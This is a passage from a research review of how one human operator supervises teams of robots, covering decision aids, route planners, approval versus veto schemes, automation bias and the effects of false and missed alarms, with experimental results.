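The experiment compared the two methods only with 12 robots, so it does not show that automatic selection raised the number of robots one person could supervise. Performance might have been better with 12 robots than with eight, or the extra four might have contributed little. A demonstration with real hardware, in which one of the researchers drove small wheeled robots around a track in five one-minute trials, adds little evidence on this point. Automatic selection improved the results with three robots.

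The result counts against a general rule that software should never choose the robot for the operator. In a pilot study, Swamy and colleagues also tried highlighting the recommended robot, but users found this confusing and preferred automatic switching, the opposite of what most RESCU participants preferred. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. The game described each robot by its position, direction and health, so an operator could quickly understand a new one. A RESCU operator also had to know which objects other robots were fetching and how much time was left. RESCU's manual display also showed operators what each robot was likely to need, which left less for automatic selection to improve.

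Software that learns an operator's priorities also learns the mistakes in them. It assumes, too, that those priorities are the same with 12 robots as with four. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that priorities may change as the team grows, and the RESCU timings suggest that they do, since operators with larger teams spent less effort on correcting routes.

*HELP* describes automatic selection in use with real robots. Along with the takeover notification described earlier, the system sends the robot's camera image directly to the remote operator's headset. A colleague on the floor can also force a takeover with a portable keyboard, so a person still makes some of the choices, though not always the person who takes control.

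### Deciding when to leave a robot

Advisory software can also alert operators when they have spent long enough on one robot. *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Gao, Cummings and Solovey, 2014) describes more fully the experiment with 24 pairs of people and 24 robots mentioned in the previous section. Participants looked for victims in the robots' camera images and marked them on a map.

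Each pair completed three 25-minute sessions. One session had no alerts. In another, after the operator had spent 30 seconds with the same robot, the software suggested switching with a message and a beep, which the operator could ignore. In the remaining session, the same alert appeared, but if the operator was still with that robot five seconds later, the software switched to another robot chosen at random.

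The alerts did not affect how many victims people found. With alerts, operators drove robots by hand more often but for shorter periods, and took less time to mark a victim after selecting a robot (p < 0.001).

Half of the pairs shared all 24 robots, and in the other half each person had 12. Among people with their own 12 robots, the average time from a victim's appearance on camera to a mark on the map was 88 seconds with suggestions, 103 seconds without alerts and 129 seconds with forced changes (p = 0.024). Gao and colleagues think that forced changes interrupted people's work and that people then needed time to regain awareness. Pairs who shared the robots showed no such difference in times. This is some evidence that suggestions work better than forced changes, but it is not strong, because the test for whether the alerts worked differently in the two kinds of team found no significant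 difference.

Sharing the robots lowered workload ratings (p = 0.042) and reduced the time spent driving by hand, again without changing how many victims people found. These differences should not be attributed to the alerts, since every pair worked under all three alert conditions.

The forced changes were also a poor test of good advice. The software forced them without regard to which robot most needed attention, and it could interrupt someone who was about to mark a victim. Gao and colleagues chose the 30-second limit partly because people in an earlier experiment had needed about 35 seconds on average to mark a victim after selecting a robot. A cut-off at that average would interrupt many searches that were going to succeed.

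The other reason for the limit was that long searches of an image tend to fail. Bertuccelli, Beckers and Cummings (2010), in *Developing Operator Models for UAV Search Scheduling*, fitted a curve to data from earlier simulated missions:

probability of finding the target = 1 / (1 + e^(0.037t − 2.3))

Here t is the length of the search in seconds. The probability is 77% for a 30-second search, 52% for one of 60 seconds and 11% for one of two minutes. Bertuccelli and colleagues used the curve to decide which images an operator should search in a limited time. In one of their examples, five images are available:

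| Image | Value if the target is found | Average search time | Probability of finding it | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 52 s | 59% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 64 s | 48% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 78 s | 36% | 2.4 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 96 s | 22% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 118 s | 11% | 0.8 |

With 250 seconds available, a scheduler that assumes every search succeeds chooses images 3 and 5, which have a total value of 14.3. Their expected value is about 3.2, because the operator will probably not find the target in image 5. Images 1, 2 and 3 can also be searched in that time, and together they have an expected value of about 5.

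The method chooses which searches to begin and assumes that the operator completes them, so it cannot be used to decide when to abandon one. The curve alone is not enough for that decision either. People stop when they find a target, so the searches that last two minutes are mostly of difficult images. Their low success rate does not show how much another ten seconds would help an operator who has already looked for 30. Advisory software would have to estimate that benefit and compare it with what the operator could achieve elsewhere in the same ten seconds.

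Bertuccelli and colleagues compared their schedules with a simulated operator who always took the most valuable image that still fitted into the time left. The schedules did about 5% better in some conditions and 20% better in others. They planned an experiment in which people would make their own schedules, adjust the software's schedules or accept them unchanged, but all the gains they report come from simulation.

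### Allocation rules tested on simulated operators

The best choice becomes much harder to calculate as a fleet grows, because each added robot multiplies the number of possible combinations of robot states. In *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021) avoid this by treating the task as a restless bandit problem, in which someone can attend to only a few of many processes at a time while the others keep changing.

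Their solution uses a number called the Whittle index. If every moment of an operator's help carried a fee, the index for each state a robot can be in would be the fee at which help stopped being worthwhile. If the index is 5 for a delivery robot stuck in a pothole and 2 for a robot approaching a difficult crossing, the operator should help the stuck robot first. The software can calculate each robot's index separately, so adding a robot does not require recalculating the indices of the others.

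The method works only if raising the fee never makes help worthwhile in a state where it was not worthwhile before. Dahiya and colleagues generated 1,000 random examples of their problem for each of three settings, and between 940 and 999 examples in each setting met this condition.

In simulations with up to four robots and two operators, the average cost of following the index stayed within about 13% of the lowest possible cost. With larger fleets, the index did better than looking one or two steps ahead, as Rosenfeld's adviser does, wherever the look-ahead methods could finish a simulated run within the ten-second limit. They could not finish in time with the largest fleets, so there is no comparison for those. With nine robots and three operators, a two-step search took about 62 seconds to choose, while looking up the index took less than two millionths of a second.

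These tests used only simulated operators, who were identical, went wherever the software sent them and lost no time in switching. The software also had the correct probability that each robot would fail, with and without help. The results show that the calculation is practical for large fleets. They leave open whether people would benefit from it, because RESCU's plan looked good under similar assumptions but did not improve scores with real operators.

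*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to software agents that share one person's attention. An agent may find the missing information itself while it waits for an answer, so the best order in which to answer the agents also depends on what each could do in the meantime. The same applies to robots that can sometimes free themselves, a case Dahiya and colleagues exclude by assuming that a robot with a fault stays stuck until someone helps.

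### What draws an operator's attention

Several recent user studies of attention involved only one robot. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), 27 people with different levels of expertise decided when to step in as a simulated robot explored a tunnel. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), 20 people supervised a real four-legged robot outdoors while also checking the objects it had detected. In *Impact of Gaze-Based Interaction and Augmentation on Human-Robot Collaboration in Critical Tasks* (2025), 18 people made the final decisions after a display directed them to high-priority regions across six screens. This work could help software judge when a robot needs a person, but nobody in these studies had to neglect one robot to help another.

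In *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026), twelve people each watched eight minutes of recorded video from two household robots while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Afterwards they replayed some of the moments when they had looked from one robot to the other and explained why.

Zhou and colleagues compared how often people looked over at a robot during each activity with that activity's share of the session. People looked more often than this share would predict during fine movements of the arm and gripper, and less often while the robot was driving or standing idle. The actions that drew people's gaze were fairly similar among those who watched the same household scene, but much less similar across all 12 participants. A display based on the average person's gaze might therefore suit some operators badly.

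The finding about idle robots suggests one reason why operators fail to notice stopped robots that need help. One participant described getting bored when a robot was stuck and becoming interested again when it seemed to discover something. If operators behave the same way, an adviser would be most useful for the robots that people are least inclined to look at. But these participants could not intervene, and a person responsible for getting a stopped robot moving again might watch it much more closely. The participants also had to talk aloud as they watched, which may have affected where they looked.

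## Aids that plan routes and assign tasks across the team

An operator whose decision aid picks which robot to attend to next still handles the robots one at a time. Planning software can take an instruction for the whole team, such as "search the north wing", and work out which robots should go and what routes they should take. Adding a robot gives the software more to plan but doesn't necessarily mean the operator has to issue more commands.

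In *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control*, Lee, Chien and colleagues (2009) distinguish three kinds of work: giving one command to the whole team, commanding robots individually, and coordinating robots that depend on one another. Giving one command takes about as long for 12 robots as for four, but commanding them individually takes about three times as long for 12 as for four. The work of coordination can grow faster still, because four robots form six pairs that could get in each other's way and 12 robots form 66.

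Most missions mix these kinds of work. If coordination is left to the software, a rough model is

busy time = work for the team + number of robots × work per robot

Suppose reviewing the team's plan takes 20% of the operator's time, and each robot adds 5% for jobs the planner can't do, such as checking camera images. Under the 70% limit on busy time, the operator can handle 10 robots. Halving the time spent reviewing plans raises this to 12, but halving the work per robot raises it to 20. A planning aid therefore raises fan-out most when it removes work the operator would otherwise repeat for every robot.

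### Commanding a group instead of single robots

Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007), in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, contrast sequencing, in which the operator manages robots one by one, with a playbook style, in which the operator chooses a coordinated plan for a group of robots and steps in if it fails. They report four experiments with 80 people in total and at most three robots in each experiment.

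In one experiment, 23 people guided three robots to goals in a maze. When the maze was complex and at least two robots needed steering by hand, the operators spread the robots out, sent whichever was closest to a goal and ignored goals far from any robot. The researchers had expected them to attend to the robots in turn. The operators finished sooner than a model of one-by-one control had predicted. They had no planning aid, so people may start managing robots as a group simply because they can't keep up with them individually.

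A command for the whole group is useful only if the robots can keep working on their own afterwards. In another experiment, 11 people used three robots to catch three opponents, and catching one required two robots close to it. The participants regularly had to leave the robots unattended to play Tetris. One command moved all three robots to a new area in roughly their existing formation. Very few people used it when the robots stopped on arrival, but more did when the robots then began searching or chasing on their own.

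The remaining multi-robot experiment tested what an operator needs to see when choosing a group plan. Thirty people planned missions in which three robots had to reach three targets at the same time or in a set sequence. For example, if the robots could arrive after 80 to 140, 100 to 160 and 120 to 180 seconds, they could arrive together only between 120 and 140 seconds, and some of those times would expose them to more danger than others. One display plotted the danger against arrival time, a second showed only the possible times, and a third showed only the danger to each robot and to the team. The fourth showed the routes on a map and let the operator change one robot's route, and the software then adjusted the others.

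People rated the map harder to use than the other displays, and the plans they made with it exposed the robots to more danger. The map was faster only when the robots had to avoid forbidden areas. Goodrich and colleagues conclude that operators sometimes do better when they adjust the goals of a group plan, such as timing and risk, than when they adjust individual robots.

### Is navigation the limit?

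Route planning software will raise fan-out only if navigation is what limits the number of robots an operator can handle. The Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon group that ran the alarm experiments tested this with simulated search-and-rescue robots. Lewis and Sycara describe the experiment in *Effects of Automation on Situation Awareness in Controlling Robot Teams*. It had 45 participants in three groups of 15, and every participant worked with teams of 4, 8 and 12 robots.

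The first group did the whole job, setting waypoints for the robots, watching the camera images and marking any victims on a map. The second group only explored. The third group only searched, turning the cameras and marking victims while the robots followed recorded routes. These routes came from people who had only explored. Routes from the first group would have given away the victims' positions, because those robots had stopped wherever someone found a victim.

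Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues (2009) found in *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* that people doing the whole job performed better with eight robots than with either four or 12. Their workload rose with each increase in team size. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010) report in *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* that, with 12 robots, the people doing the whole job found half as many victims as those who only searched, and reported a higher workload.

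People who only explored covered about the same area as people who also searched, which suggests that navigation already took all the attention they could give it. Lewis, Wang and colleagues (2009) report in *Using Humans as Sensors in Robotic Search* that adding robots strained navigation more than visual search. Relief from navigation therefore seems to have helped more as the team grew, as one would expect from an aid that raises the number of robots one person can supervise.

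The search-only group placed their marks more accurately than people doing the whole job (p < 0.0001), though accuracy fell in both groups as the robot team grew. Because accurate marking depends on awareness, this suggests that doing only the search did not obviously reduce it.

However, nobody in this experiment used a planning aid. The recorded routes were like a planner that worked as well as a person and needed no supervision. The results show how much an operator could gain from handing over navigation, but real software might choose worse routes or need help when a robot got stuck.

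### Automated routes for 24 robots

The researchers then replaced the recorded routes with planning software, which Wang, Lewis and Chien describe in *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*. The planner uses a shared map that gives the probability that each cell contains an obstacle. It generates possible destinations, favours those where a robot would learn most about unexplored space, and links the ones a robot could probably travel between. It then looks for the path that would reveal the most. Each robot sends its path to some nearby robots, and the planner gives less value to places that another robot plans to visit.

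This time 120 people worked in pairs, and each pair had 24 robots. Half of the pairs set waypoints and half used the planner, taking manual control only to free stuck robots. Within each half, some pairs shared all the robots and others had 12 each. Wang and colleagues give these averages for the 30 pairs who shared:

| Measure | Automated routes | Waypoints set by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Victims found | 15.9 | 12.3 |
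| Area explored | 730 m² | 639 m² |
| Times a victim left a camera's view unmarked | 69.7 | 43.1 |
| Error in marked positions | 0.52 m | 0.67 m |
| Time from selecting a robot to marking a victim | 31.4 s | 18.6 s |

All five differences were significant. Pairs who set waypoints by hand gave no waypoints to about four robots on average, and gave about eight others only one set. They had more robots than they could use, while the planner kept all the robots moving. This suggests that automating the routes put more robots to work, though every pair had the same number of robots.

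Wang and colleagues attribute the extra victims entirely to the larger area, because the number found per square metre did not differ significantly (p = 0.640). The larger area may not explain all of them, since the area rose by 14% and the number of victims found by 29%. Lewis and Sycara report no significant difference in area explored for the whole experiment, which included pairs with 12 robots each. Among the pairs with their own robots, those using the planner found 22% more victims per square metre, so the planner seems to have helped them search more thoroughly.

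The evidence on awareness is mixed. People marked victims more accurately with automated routes, but took longer to place a mark after selecting a robot. Lewis and Sycara suggest that operators who set waypoints know where the robots are from working with the map, while operators with automated routes spend more time watching the cameras. Consistent with this, people with automated routes took less time overall from a victim's first appearance to a mark (p = 0.034). In *Process and performance in human-robot teams*, Lewis, Lee and colleagues (2011) nevertheless interpret the measures of how people worked as a sign that automated routes may weaken awareness.

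Operators also left more victim appearances unmarked per victim found, about 4.4 with automated routes compared with 3.5 with manual waypoints. One victim can appear several times, so these are not counts of people missed. Still, the higher ratio shows that the planner delivered images faster than operators could examine them.

Reports differ on whether automated routes reduced workload. Lewis and Sycara state that people with automated routes reported less workload. In *Towards an understanding of the impact of autonomous path planning* (2010), Scerri, Velagapudi and colleagues compared the same two ways of controlling 24 robots. They found clearly better performance with automated routes but no significant drop in workload. Operators may have used the time saved on navigation to look at more images.

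Pairs who shared the robots could organise themselves as they liked. Eleven pairs controlled the whole team jointly, 12 divided it between them and seven mixed the two approaches. Joint pairs found more victims than pairs who divided the team (p = 0.012). However, eight of the 11 joint pairs had automated routes, compared with three of the 12 pairs who divided the team, so some of the joint pairs' advantage probably came from the planner. In a second test that allowed for the planner, organisation still made a difference to the number of victims found per square metre (p = 0.042).

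### The images that remain

Once software plans the routes, most of the work that still grows with the number of robots is examining camera images. The same group tried to reduce this work by replacing live video with panoramas, which robots took at chosen points and operators could search when they had time. The group expected panoramas to help most with large teams, where live images come too fast to watch.

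Lewis and Sycara report a comparison with 4, 8 and 12 robots that did not support this. With panoramas, people found about as many victims and covered about as much area as with live video, but they marked positions less accurately. The live-video group came from the earlier experiment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Operators still had to navigate the robots, which might have hidden any benefit from panoramas.

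In a later study, *Asynchronous Control with ATR for Large Robot Teams*, Brooks, Scerri and colleagues also used automated routes. They gave 30 people 12 robots each and compared live video with the image queue described earlier, which now also ranked images by how likely they were to contain a victim. People found about nine victims with either display but missed fewer with the queue (7.2 against 8.7, p = 0.012).

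The larger difference was that operators took manual control of a robot 16 times per session with live video and less than once with the queue. Brooks and colleagues explain that operators watching live video often drive a robot to find out where it is and which way it is facing. Good route planning had not removed that need. With the image queue, operators could mark victims without stopping or steering a robot, so the queue cut work that would otherwise have grown with the number of robots. Brooks and colleagues did not test whether this would let people supervise more than 12 robots.

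### RoboLeader with four and eight robots

RoboLeader is a software agent that revises robots' routes and asks the operator to approve them. Chen, Barnes and colleagues tested it with 30 people at the US Army Research Laboratory (*RoboLeader*, 2010) and gave the agent to half of them. Everyone completed one mission with four robots and one with eight, each lasting up to about half an hour. The robots patrolled a simulated town on planned routes while participants looked for ten armed insurgents and ten roadside bombs.

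Six times per mission, an event made a robot's route unusable or out of date. If a street was blocked, RoboLeader found the robots whose routes used it and planned a detour from the last usable point before the obstruction to the first one after it, which kept as much of the original patrol as possible. If headquarters reported an urgent location, RoboLeader planned one route there and another to the original destination. It also sent robots that had finished early to unsearched areas when this would shorten the mission. The operator could accept or change each proposal, so this was management by consent.

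| Average per mission | Four robots, no agent | Four robots, RoboLeader | Eight robots, no agent | Eight robots, RoboLeader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, out of 20 | 15.0 | 15.4 | 12.3 | 12.5 |
| Awareness score | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 67.4 | 61.3 | 71.4 | 67.1 |

People found fewer targets, scored lower on questions about the situation and reported a higher workload with eight robots than with four, and all three differences were significant. RoboLeader made no significant difference to any of these measures. With its help, people found 0.4 more targets with four robots and 0.3 more with eight, and rated their workload about six points lower with four robots and four points lower with eight. RoboLeader did shorten missions by 13%, from an average of 23.8 minutes to 20.7.

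These results are evidence against the idea that RoboLeader raised fan-out, but it had little opportunity to do so in this experiment. There were six route changes whether the team had four robots or eight, so doubling the team did not double the planning that RoboLeader could take over. The number of camera images did double, but RoboLeader could not help search them because it could not recognise targets. The town also contained the same 20 targets in both missions, which limited what extra robots could add.

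Better planning may not account for all the time saved. People without RoboLeader first had to notice that a route needed changing, whereas RoboLeader's proposals also alerted the other group that something had happened. A third group that received only an alert would have shown how much the proposed routes added.

People with RoboLeader opened the robots' camera images less often than people without it, and the difference was larger with eight robots. Chen and colleagues call this complacency, although the number of images people opened was not significantly related to the number of targets they found. The difference may also have arisen because people without RoboLeader opened images to check on the robots' progress.

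RoboLeader helped more in a study with three vehicles. In *Human-Agent Teaming For Robot Management In Multitasking Environments*, participants managed the routes of their own crewed vehicle, a drone and a ground robot while watching for threats around them. They detected more targets and reported a lower workload when RoboLeader handled some or all of the route management than when they did it all themselves. This shows that RoboLeader can free attention for another task, but a study with only three vehicles can't show whether it would let one person supervise a larger team.

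### How often a planner should ask for approval

When the operator must approve every plan, the workload depends partly on how often the software proposes a new one. If each review takes 15 seconds, a new plan every 30 seconds would take up half the operator's time, and a new plan every two minutes would take up an eighth.

In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues studied this with a simulated team of two search aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft. The team had to find moving targets, track those that might be hostile and destroy the hostile ones. The planner was decentralised, meaning the vehicles divided the tasks among themselves without waiting for a central computer.

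The vehicles divided tasks among themselves by auction. Suppose the operator asks for a search in the north-east. A nearby aircraft calculates that the search would add 8 points to the value of its plan, while the boat would gain only 3, so the aircraft gets the task. The vehicles repeat the bidding until no two claim the same task. A new vehicle could join in without the operator having to decide what it should do.

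The software planned its search only four waypoints ahead because the calculation grows exponentially with path length, so it could miss promising areas further away. Operators could add searches of those areas. They also identified targets and authorised weapons. A comparison screen showed the current schedule, the software's proposal and a working version. If the operator dragged an extra task into the working version, the software either recalculated that version or rejected the task as impossible.

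Thirty-one people each did three ten-minute sessions. The software prompted them to look at a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds (roughly 20, 13 or 5 times per session). It could have produced a new plan about every ten seconds, but the researchers held plans back to keep the intervals regular.

Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, found that rapid replanning could cause a high workload and worse performance among people who ignored prompts to replan and chose their own times instead.

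Only nine of the 31 participants consistently followed the software's pace, and they performed significantly better than the rest. They still changed about 30% of the plans it proposed. They also played video games more than average, and none had military experience. The participants who did have military experience had negative attitudes to uncrewed vehicles. Skill or attitude could explain some of the difference in performance, so telling the others to follow the prompts might not raise them to the same level.

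Even these nine covered less area and found fewer targets at the fastest pace, with prompts every 30 seconds, than with prompts every two minutes. They did about as well at 45 seconds as at two minutes. The drop at the fastest pace may be partly because the vehicles searched when they had no other task. With longer intervals, new tracking and attack tasks waited longer for approval, which left more time for searching. The longer wait would be less acceptable in a mission that depended on quick responses.

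### What people added to the planner

Cummings and colleagues then compared the nine with one operator who accepted every proposal, usually within half a second, and never added a search. This operator completed 27 sessions, nine at each pace. They made the comparison to show what human guidance adds to the same planner.

People who guided the planner found 20% to 50% more targets than the obedient operator, depending on how often prompts came. They covered up to 30% more area with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds, but no more area with prompts every two minutes. They still found more targets at that slowest pace, which suggests they chose better places to search or better times to revisit them.

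Guidance made no measurable difference to tracking or to the number of hostile targets destroyed (p = 0.974 for targets destroyed). The software already tracked targets 79% to 99% of the time, and once an operator had identified a target as hostile, the armed aircraft followed it automatically until the order to fire. Clear rules and fast calculation were enough for that job, whereas people could help decide where an unseen target might be hiding.

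The 50% figure is for the best third of the participants. Cummings and colleagues left the other 22 out of this comparison, so it does not show whether an ordinary operator would improve or worsen the planner's results. The figure also combines the effects of two kinds of guidance, changing proposed schedules and adding new searches, and either could have produced most of the gain.

The nine participants were busy 44% of the time on average, well below the 70% limit, which suggests they could have supervised more vehicles. But that percentage excludes time spent watching the screen, and the team always had four vehicles, so the experiment did not test larger teams.

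### Separating the aid from the robots' autonomy

Planning software is a decision aid if the operator reviews its plans, but part of the robots' autonomy if the robots carry out those plans without review. Operators using the planner for 24 robots neither approved nor compared routes, so the gain should be attributed mainly to the robots' autonomy, as with Olsen and Wood's maze robots, which planned their own paths.

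Comparisons that keep the planner the same are better evidence about aids. When routes were automated in both conditions, the image queue reduced the number of missed victims. With Goodrich and colleagues' displays, plans for robots with the same abilities were better or worse depending on the display. The comparison with the obedient operator served a similar purpose, but it measured the value of human guidance more than that of the screen supporting it. All three comparisons kept the team size fixed.

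Autonomy can also change how useful an aid is. In Goodrich and colleagues' remaining experiment, 16 people guided one robot while doing arithmetic. They took longer to notice that the robot had stopped when it could follow waypoints than when they steered it by hand. An alarm removed this difference. An aid tested only with simple robots might therefore seem unnecessary, even though operators of more capable robots would need it.

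A full test would cross the two factors:

| | No decision aid | Decision aid |
|---|---|---|
| Operator plans | Sets every route unaided | Sets every route and sees a preview of its effects |
| Software plans | Software carries out its plan at once | Software proposes a plan, and the operator can preview changes, edit and approve it |

Comparing the rows would show the effect of automated planning, and comparing the columns that of the aid. Every group would work with, say, 4, 8, 12 and 16 robots, with more blocked routes and targets for the larger teams. Both cells of the bottom row would have to use the same planner. Suppose operators did best with four robots when they set every route unaided, and with 12 when the software planned and acted alone. If adding the approval screen raised the scores but left 12 as the best number, the increase from four to 12 would be due to autonomy and the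 higher scores to the aid.

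## Wrong advice and actions taken unless vetoed

An approval screen prevents bad actions only if the operator checks the plan and can tell whether it is bad. Operators are less likely to check when the software is usually right, because most checks find nothing wrong and other robots are waiting.

In a hypothetical case, one person supervises four delivery robots. For the first, the planner proposes a route along a street that closed this morning, and the operator approves it without opening the map. The second has a flat battery but no alarm appears, so the operator leaves it standing for ten minutes. The third has raised six false alarms about its camera, and the operator ignores the seventh, which is real. The fourth has rerouted itself all afternoon, and when it needs help the operator doesn't know where it is.

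Approving the closed street and overlooking the flat battery are examples of automation bias. A related term, complacency, means watching automation less closely than its record of errors warrants. Ignoring the real camera alarm is the opposite mistake, because the operator has learned to trust the alarm too little. The automation may have made no error with the fourth robot, but the operator has lost situation awareness from having nothing to do.

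### The price of a skipped check

Suppose a planning aid is right 90% of the time and makes 40 proposals in a session, so four of them are wrong. Suppose also that an operator who spends 15 seconds on each proposal catches three of the four errors, while one who spends five seconds catches only one.

| | Careful operator | Hurried operator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals caught | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong actions carried out | 1 | 3 |
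| Share of all decisions that go wrong | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| Time spent checking | 600 s | 200 s |

The hurried operator saves 400 seconds and lets through two more wrong actions. That might be worthwhile if the robots handle parcels but terrible if they handle weapons. The fan-out equation includes the time saved but leaves out the errors. With a neglect time of 150 seconds, it gives the careful operator a fan-out of 11 and the hurried one a fan-out of 31. A prediction based on timings can therefore show a gain in capacity when the operator has only become more complacent.

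The table leaves out good proposals that operators wrongly reject, a mistake they are more likely to make when they are suspicious of the aid. It also doesn't include an unaided operator for comparison. If people planning for themselves would get six of the 40 decisions wrong, even the hurried operator is better off with the aid.

### Consent and veto with up to four aircraft

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared manual control with management by consent, in which the decision aid acts only if the operator approves, and management by exception, in which it acts unless the operator vetoes. Exception should save more time than consent, because the operator doesn't have to approve good proposals. The experiment used up to four simulated aircraft and aids of differing accuracy. According to Cummings and Mitchell, consent had significant advantages over manual control and produced the best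 performance and awareness, while the results for exception were mixed.

Later experiments did not show the same advantage. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues describe two of them in *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference*, edited by Vincenzi (2004). In one, 16 people supervised two or four aircraft in 16-minute missions. Software drew red boxes around suspected targets in camera images, and participants corrected the boxes before accepting or rejecting the result. They also reviewed proposed route changes and rejected any that crossed a threat area or another aircraft's route.

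The software was right 75% of the time on both tasks for one group, and on 98% of the images and all the routes for the other. Everyone worked under both consent and exception. Under exception, the software acted on an image after 40 seconds and on a route after 15 seconds unless the operator intervened.

People with the less reliable software processed fewer images and made more errors (p < 0.01). Performance was similar under consent and exception, with neither consistently better. Participants spent an average of 12 seconds on an image under both, so they nearly always answered long before the 40 seconds ran out, and exception worked like consent in practice.

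The other experiment gave another 16 people, each with four aircraft, shorter limits of 15 or 40 seconds for images and 10 or 15 seconds for routes. The software acted by itself on 12.4% of the images with the 15-second limit and 1% with the 40-second limit. People still did most of the work by hand, and there was no overall difference between consent and exception.

Under exception, participants rated their workload higher with the shorter time limit than with the longer one, but the limit made little difference under consent. Ruff and colleagues suggest that people hurried under exception because a wrong action could go ahead if they didn't veto it in time.

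These participants had little time to spare. The average image took 11.7 seconds and the average route 7.2 seconds with the shorter limits. With 66 images and 16 route changes per mission, that is about 887 of the 960 seconds available. Some of that time probably passed before the operator started a task, so the true busy time may have been lower. Even so, the participants did not let the software handle more of the images, though one might expect people this busy to do so.

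Consent did better only in the 2002 study, for two likely reasons. The later experiments had no manual condition, so they could not show an advantage over manual control, which had been consent's clearest advantage. Operators also rarely let the software act alone, so the later experiments compared two versions of much the same procedure. Cummings and Mitchell also object that the studies applied one level of automation to flying, navigation and the mission together, which makes it hard to tell which task benefited.

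The results do not show that letting software act unless vetoed is safe. In a mission with 66 images, software that acts alone on 12.4% of them would handle about eight and, at 75% reliability, get about two wrong. Ruff and colleagues do not report how many wrong actions the software took this way. In the MAUVE experiment described earlier, strikes on wrong targets were too rare to show whether the veto aid encouraged them.

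### False alarms and silent failures

Alarms can fail by sounding when nothing is wrong or by staying silent when something is. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) notes that designers typically set the threshold low because they assume that missing a fault is worse than raising a false alarm. It adds that designers do not always realise that frequent false alarms lead people to ignore real ones (the "cry wolf" effect).

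Even accurate software can produce mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose it checks each of ten robots once a minute, and six of the 600 checks in an hour coincide with a real fault. If it catches all six but also raises an alarm on 3% of the other checks, the operator gets about 24 alarms, of which 18 are false, even though the software is right in 97% of its checks.

Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alarm, from reliance, which is getting on with other work when there is no alarm. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether false alarms damage only compliance and missed faults damage only reliance. The experiment involved 32 students and no robots. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and pressed a key when its value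 left a safe range.

One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, and two had alarms that were right in 60% of the 80 trials. One of these imperfect alarms caught every failure but gave 32 false alarms, and the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The table shows each group's d′, a measure of how well people told failures from normal readings (higher is better). The number of mistakes is calculated from how often participants agreed with the alarm.

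| Alarm | Mistakes about the gauge in 80 trials | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.03 |
| Perfect | about 4 | 3.20 |
| 32 false alarms | about 15 | 2.04 |
| 32 missed failures | about 9 | 2.61 |

People who received false alarms accepted 35% of them, or about 11 of 32. They rejected only about 7% of the true alarms, so in this experiment believing false alarms was a much bigger problem than ignoring real ones. The gauge was hard to read, which may be why people often accepted the alarm.

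People with the alarm that missed failures overlooked only 5% of the failures it missed. Most of their mistakes were reports of failures that had not happened, which they made in 18% of the trials where the alarm was silent and nothing was wrong. They seem to have watched the gauge so suspiciously that they saw problems that were not there.

False alarms also made people rely less on the alarm when it was silent. The alarm prone to false alarms was always right when silent, so people could safely have ignored the gauge and concentrated on the joystick. They did not, and their tracking in those silent trials was worse than that of people with the perfect alarm (p < 0.01). The equivalent for an operator with several robots would be checking healthy robots because the alarms had been wrong about others.

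On average, the two groups with unreliable alarms did worse than the group with no alarm, both at tracking and at detecting failures (p = 0.01 for each). So an alarm that is wrong 40% of the time can be worse than no alarm. The error rate at which this happens could be quite different for a real fleet, because half of these trials contained a failure and the operator had only one gauge to watch.

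Dixon and colleagues report that Levinthal and Wickens (2005) also found, with several uncrewed aircraft, that false alarms disrupted people's other work at least as much as missed events did. The result is therefore less likely to be specific to tasks with gauges and joysticks.

People also differ in how they handle an imperfect aid. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Chen, Barnes and Kenny studied operators who managed four ground robots with RoboLeader, the route-planning agent from the previous section. Research by Chen's group suggests that people with poor attentional control, meaning a limited ability to focus and shift attention deliberately, rely more on automated aids regardless of how reliable the aids are. Chien and colleagues cite this as a reason to test alarm displays at more than one level of reliability. If this is right,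 some people catch far fewer wrong proposals than the average, and they might need smaller robot teams or more training.

### Alarm lists that leave out faults

The Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon group directly tested the effect of missed faults, using the open alarm list and the shortest-first queue described earlier. They first reported the experiment in *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012), and Chien and colleagues reanalysed it in 2018.

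Forty-eight students each supervised six robots for 15 minutes, looking for victims and repairing faults. Each person used one of the two displays, which reported either 90% or 50% of the faults. Each robot's route contained four faults, or 24 in all, so the display would miss two or three at the 90% level and 12 at the 50% level. It gave no false alarms, and the researchers told participants that it was imperfect.

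With 90% of faults reported, operators repaired more robots (p = 0.018) and more victims appeared on the robots' cameras (p = 0.032), presumably because robots spent less time standing still. But operators marked a smaller share of the victims that appeared (p = 0.019). Chien and colleagues suggest that frequent alarms kept people busy with repairs, which were supposed to be the secondary task.

A simpler possible explanation for the falling share is that robots delivered more images than the operator could use, as in the experiments with automated routes. An operator who always marks 15 victims marks 50% of them when 30 appear and 38% when 40 appear. The 2018 paper lists the share of victims missed as a separate result, but it follows from the share marked, since every victim that appeared was either marked or missed.

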